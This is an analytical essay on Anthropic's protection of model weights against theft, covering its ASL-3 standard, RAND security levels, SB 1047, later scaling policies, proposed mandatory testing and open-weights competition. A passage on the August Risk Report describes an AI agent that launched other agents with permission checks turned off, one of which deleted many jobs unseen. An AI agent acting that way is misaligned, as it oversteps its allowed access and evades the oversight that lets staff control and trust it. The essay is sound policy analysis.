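Habryka showed that the policy was unclear, but not that Anthropic had breached it. Anthropic's two defences are hard to reconcile, since Clinton relied on the insider exclusion, while Karnofsky's definition means the standard still covers most data center staff. Neither side had public test results from the machines that run Claude to show whether those staff could extract the weights. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

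Habryka was also unsure whether strong weight security is good for the world. If rivals could easily steal a model, he suggested, companies would hesitate to spend $100 billion on training one, and the race between them might slow. Other governments could also inspect a stolen model for dangers to themselves. But weak security would also make it easier for others to steal the model and run it without safeguards, so his argument is much weaker for a model that could help people make weapons.

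### Theft by states

In public, Anthropic's leadership has put more emphasis on the state attackers that ASL-3 excludes. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of China's large-scale industrial espionage. He said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million were just a few lines of code, and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding.

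A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model at once, with far less computing power than training requires, but the stolen model does not improve as the developer moves on to better ones. Algorithmic secrets are methods for building models. They are useless to a thief without the chips and data to train a model, but a state that has those can use the methods repeatedly.

Weights and algorithms also need different defences. Two kilobytes of code would pass through the hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second in under two milliseconds, and an employee could memorise the idea behind an algorithm. Anthropic says its wider security programme also protects other intellectual property, but the ASL-3 standard focuses on weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its past safety targets, the company listed extra protection for its most valuable algorithms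 in February 2026 as a candidate for a set of ambitious security projects. It chose two other projects.

Amodei's warning does not contradict the scope of ASL-3, because he was talking about secrets a state would want for building its own models, while the standard protects weights against people who might use them for a basic weapons project. Version 2.2 also reserved protection against state-level theft for more capable models, such as one that could dramatically speed up AI development.

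The original reason for excluding states has become harder to defend. It assumed that a stolen model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That was plausible for known biological weapons, but Claude Mythos Preview later found serious flaws in every major operating system, and a state that stole it could search for such flaws without restrictions. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 Risk Report still keeps state attackers with new zero-day attacks out of scope, but now on the grounds that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop them. This is much less reassuring than Anthropic's position in 2025, when it considered such protection unnecessary.

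### Why one company cannot reach SL5

RAND, an American research organisation, set out the usual scale for weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defences by the strongest attacker they can stop. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, with roughly ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 people and $1 billion.

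ASL-3 targets roughly the same outside attackers as SL3 but commits Anthropic to less protection against insiders. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community, according to Blockchain News. Money is not the only obstacle, since a state can tamper with hardware before delivery, coerce an employee's family or save several zero-days for one operation. A company has no intelligence service to warn it of such plans and no legal power to investigate them.

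A developer should still attempt SL4 even though SL5 is difficult, because each improvement stops some attackers and makes theft harder for the rest. Anthropic's new policy replaced the loosely defined higher safety levels with a public roadmap of goals and with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company can change the contents at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust.

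### Progress by October 2026

The first of the two ambitious projects was a small trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical protection. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so staff could focus on general hardening. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

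By October the outlook had improved. Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need, begun to introduce them, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. That is generous, because it had not focused on the physical protection included in its original plan, and physical access was the central issue in the dispute over cloud providers.

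The second project produced a prototype of inference verification, which checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now attaches digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and these have detected one harmless glitch. The technique would help reveal an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it does nothing against someone who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere.

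Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of general security improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centers to the list, because it is building more of its own. The deadline may be too late, since Anthropic itself considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development. A state would have far more reason to steal a model like that.

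The August Risk Report predicts that weight theft will become harder to prevent, for three reasons summarised on ai.rud.is. Anthropic keeps adding computing providers whose security varies, and AI is improving faster than defences against skilled attackers. Better safeguards also make theft more attractive, because strict customer checks and defences against distillation close off easier ways to exploit the model. A developer that strengthens its safeguards may therefore need to strengthen its weight security to keep the risk of theft from rising.

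The report lists ten controls, including hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them without saying which, so an outside reader cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

An incident in the same report shows how a gap can arise inside the company. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned about the agents only from the deletion. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, and it aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development by January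 1, 2027. Nothing suggests that the agents accessed any weights, but a thief with similar access would have avoided deleting anything and might have gone unnoticed.

The August report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. In thezvi's view, its theft would be extremely bad, and security that isn't designed to stop nation-states is not good enough for it. The objection is strong because outside customers cannot use Model 2, and so cannot jailbreak it. Apart from misuse by people with internal access, theft is the main way malicious actors could gain use of it.

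## What Anthropic asks of governments and other developers

Anthropic's controls protect only Anthropic's models, so an attacker who cannot get dangerous help from Claude may find another company's models easier to jailbreak or steal. In 2024 California nearly required every large developer to have both deployment safeguards and model weight security.

### SB 1047 and the two letters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity, including against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with significant resources. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards against critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon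 or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Anthropic's first scaling policy also put security before training and safeguards before use. The bill would also have required developers to report a theft of weights to the state within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of a critical harm.

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support an earlier draft of the bill. It would have created a state agency to set standards and let the state sue a developer over a weak safety plan before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew which measures worked best, and that regulators might well enforce the wrong ones. It proposed that developers publish a safety plan but choose its contents themselves. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a company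 had no plan, failed to follow its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a developer whose poor plan had contributed would share the liability.

Anthropic's July and August letters both support safety and security plans, which could cover weight theft, but neither discusses theft as a danger. The July letter mentions weights once, where Anthropic asks that a court remedy be changed from deleting a model's weights to keeping a few copies under high security. The August letter does not mention weights. Anthropic also wanted 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. Under the final bill's definitions, the longer deadline would have applied to stolen weights too, and copies can spread widely in that time.

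Liability also gives developers less incentive to prevent theft than to prevent jailbreaks. When someone misuses a model through the developer's own service, the developer may have logs that connect the harm to the model. A thief running a private copy leaves no such record, and victims would struggle to prove which model was used. Developers have a commercial reason to guard their weights, but it depends on what the company itself would lose, which could be far less than the damage to everyone else.

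By August the legislature had dropped the new agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. In an August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders in advance. Amodei also predicted in the letter that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three.

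In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill on September 29. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. The first objection is serious, but the second applies poorly to theft and jailbreaks, because a thief chooses where to run a stolen model and a jailbreaker can get weapons advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

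A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed a successor, SB 53, which focused on making developers disclose their safety practices.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table lists the three capabilities for which those recommendations cover theft, as of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

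| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at ASL-3 or better | Guard against misuse by individuals and small teams, including opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Guard against well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND SL4 |
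| Automate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, comprehensive records, better red-teaming and published risk reports | Guard against state-backed groups and malicious insiders, probably with security near SL4 |

In each case, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument must cover both "usage of product surfaces" and "theft of model weights". Anthropic first applied this reasoning to its own models and now proposes it as a standard for all developers.

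The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it commits to is clearest for novel weapons. It recommends SL4, which covers routine state attacks, but commits only to ASL-3, which does not cover them. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously for known weapons, but makes no such prediction for novel ones.

Anthropic attributes the split to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

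A similar problem affects weight security. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If Anthropic made its own weights impossible to steal, that risk would fall only to 18.5%, while halving the risk at all five companies would cut it to 11.9%. If thieves who gave up on Anthropic tried a rival instead, Anthropic's solo effort would reduce the risk even less.

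This is a good reason to want common rules, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to stop short of SL4, since its own security still lowers the total risk. Better security also doesn't require a pause, although isolated networks slow researchers down.

The policy includes two promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. If all its competitors have strong protections, it will match them, delaying development if necessary until it can. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design a novel pathogen without crossing that threshold would trigger neither promise. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

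In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic has weakened its future security commitments without lowering any existing protection. They are more troubled that it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. But the old policy already let Anthropic relax its standards if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones, and they prefer honest limits to promises the company would not keep. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They think it could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

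Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, is harsher. Because Anthropic says its recommendations are what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, he infers that any developer doing less, including Anthropic, is not doing enough. He also asks who decides whether a developer's argument is strong. Anthropic would judge its own arguments, and he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs. He recognises that a government with an arbitrary veto could abuse it, and he sees no solution yet.

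His first point is hard to answer. Anthropic can reply that falling behind would be worse, but that is a reason to accept a higher risk, and the company should describe it that way. His second point is a problem for any flexible standard, and Anthropic's June proposal was partly meant to solve it.

### From disclosure to mandatory testing

Anthropic called on June 10, 2026 for mandatory testing that went beyond President Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had since removed any doubt about the risk to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow.

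He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The outsiders could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In either case, the developer would no longer make the final judgement.

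Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its legislative proposal, gives weight security a section of its own. Developers would have to:

- secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders;
- describe their security programme publicly in general terms, and in detail to a government agency on request;
- test their defences regularly;
- have channels for reporting distillation attacks.

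The summary lists well-resourced state actors as a threat but does not specify a RAND security level. Amodei says companies should work with the government against major attackers, which fits Anthropic's view that no company can stop the most capable states alone.

This is a large change from July 2024, when Anthropic opposed both a new agency and most enforcement before harm occurs. It is less of a reversal than it seems, because Amodei had predicted that stricter rules might make sense within a few years. Anthropic's position on theft has changed more, from saying almost nothing about it to asking for an explicit legal duty.

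That duty matters because the power to block a release does not prevent theft. A model that regulators find too dangerous for the public is still stored on the developer's computers, and thieves can learn from the decision that it is worth stealing. A law that required only testing would leave the most dangerous models exposed to theft.

The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure, but only from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. These financial limits exempt start-ups, but they only partly address Newsom's objection, because a smaller company could still produce a dangerous model.

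In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, but slowing down makes it more important, because a stolen model stays valuable for longer when better models arrive more slowly.

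Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic announced alongside the essay that it was postponing a model's release because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. The company also limited staff use of the model while it strengthened monitoring, and Amodei said the delay could extend beyond January. The postponement did not stop training. Anthropic promised only to experiment with a two-week wait before using frontier models to train new ones, though Amodei wrote in the essay that he preferred pauses in training to limits on computing power for research.

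The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will hold a model back without a binding promise to do so, which critics of the new policy had doubted. But the delay mainly addresses misuse of the product, not theft of the model's weights.

### Open-weights models and distillation

How much Anthropic gains by guarding its weights depends on how far open models trail its own. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

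Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then released them under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

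Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals can run an open model privately and use teams of AI agents to break into networks and spread through them, whereas Anthropic decides who may use Mythos.

Against cyberattacks, weight security mostly delays misuse. If open models trail by four to seven months, securing a new model's weights keeps its abilities from most criminals for about that long. The delay is useful if defenders use it to find and fix flaws, and Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to let them do so. The figures do not show how quickly open models are catching up in biology, where a few months would help less because vaccines and other defences take longer to prepare.

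Distillation can shorten the delay. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude and other American models, then training their own models on those answers. A classifier that looks for weapons questions won't flag the requests if they concern ordinary programming, so developers need other ways to detect distillation. Anthropic asks lawmakers to make clear that these attacks are illegal and to help American labs share information about them. It also wants tighter controls on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers.

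Anthropic believes these measures could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the leading open models continue to come from China, that lead would also extend how long American weights are worth guarding. But the benefit depends on the controls working and on no company elsewhere releasing a comparable model.

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed that dangerous open models may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the ban would be unlikely to cover terrorists and criminals. He asked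 instead for curbs on chip sales and large-scale distillation, and for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Many technology companies had signed an open letter defending open weights. According to Amodei, they argued that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company said small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies.

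This argument is fairly strong for software. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never be invited into a restricted scheme, but can use an open model to find and fix a flaw. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast users install the fixes. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He expects defence to take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. He wants tests to settle the question for each model before release.

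Testing may come close to a ban for the most capable open models. Z.ai said it had added request screening, monitoring and refusal training to GLM-5.3, but none of these is certain to remain once someone downloads the model, so an accurate test would have to be run without them. Zvi thinks open models presumably cannot meet Anthropic's standard even for known weapons. Amodei leaves open the possibility of new methods, such as training models in separable modules, a subject of research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. Unless such methods work, a dangerous open model would fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities could pass.

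American law cannot stop a Chinese company from posting weights online. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks such an agreement may be possible for biological weapons, since China has an interest in preventing them too.

Critics had accused Anthropic of opposing open weights to protect its business. Amodei answered that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. The measures he proposes instead would also help Anthropic commercially, because limits on chips and distillation hold back its Chinese rivals, and a testing regime could keep the strongest free models off the American market. He justifies the chip and distillation limits mainly by the danger of authoritarian governments gaining military superiority, and secondarily by misuse.

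A commercial motive would not make Anthropic's argument wrong, and some evidence counts against the suspicion that the company is acting out of self-interest. Its proposal would let the government block Claude too, and it has just delayed one of its own releases. The suspicion is most reasonable when a rule's benefit to Anthropic is clearer than its effect on safety. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would have been such a rule, and Amodei opposed it.
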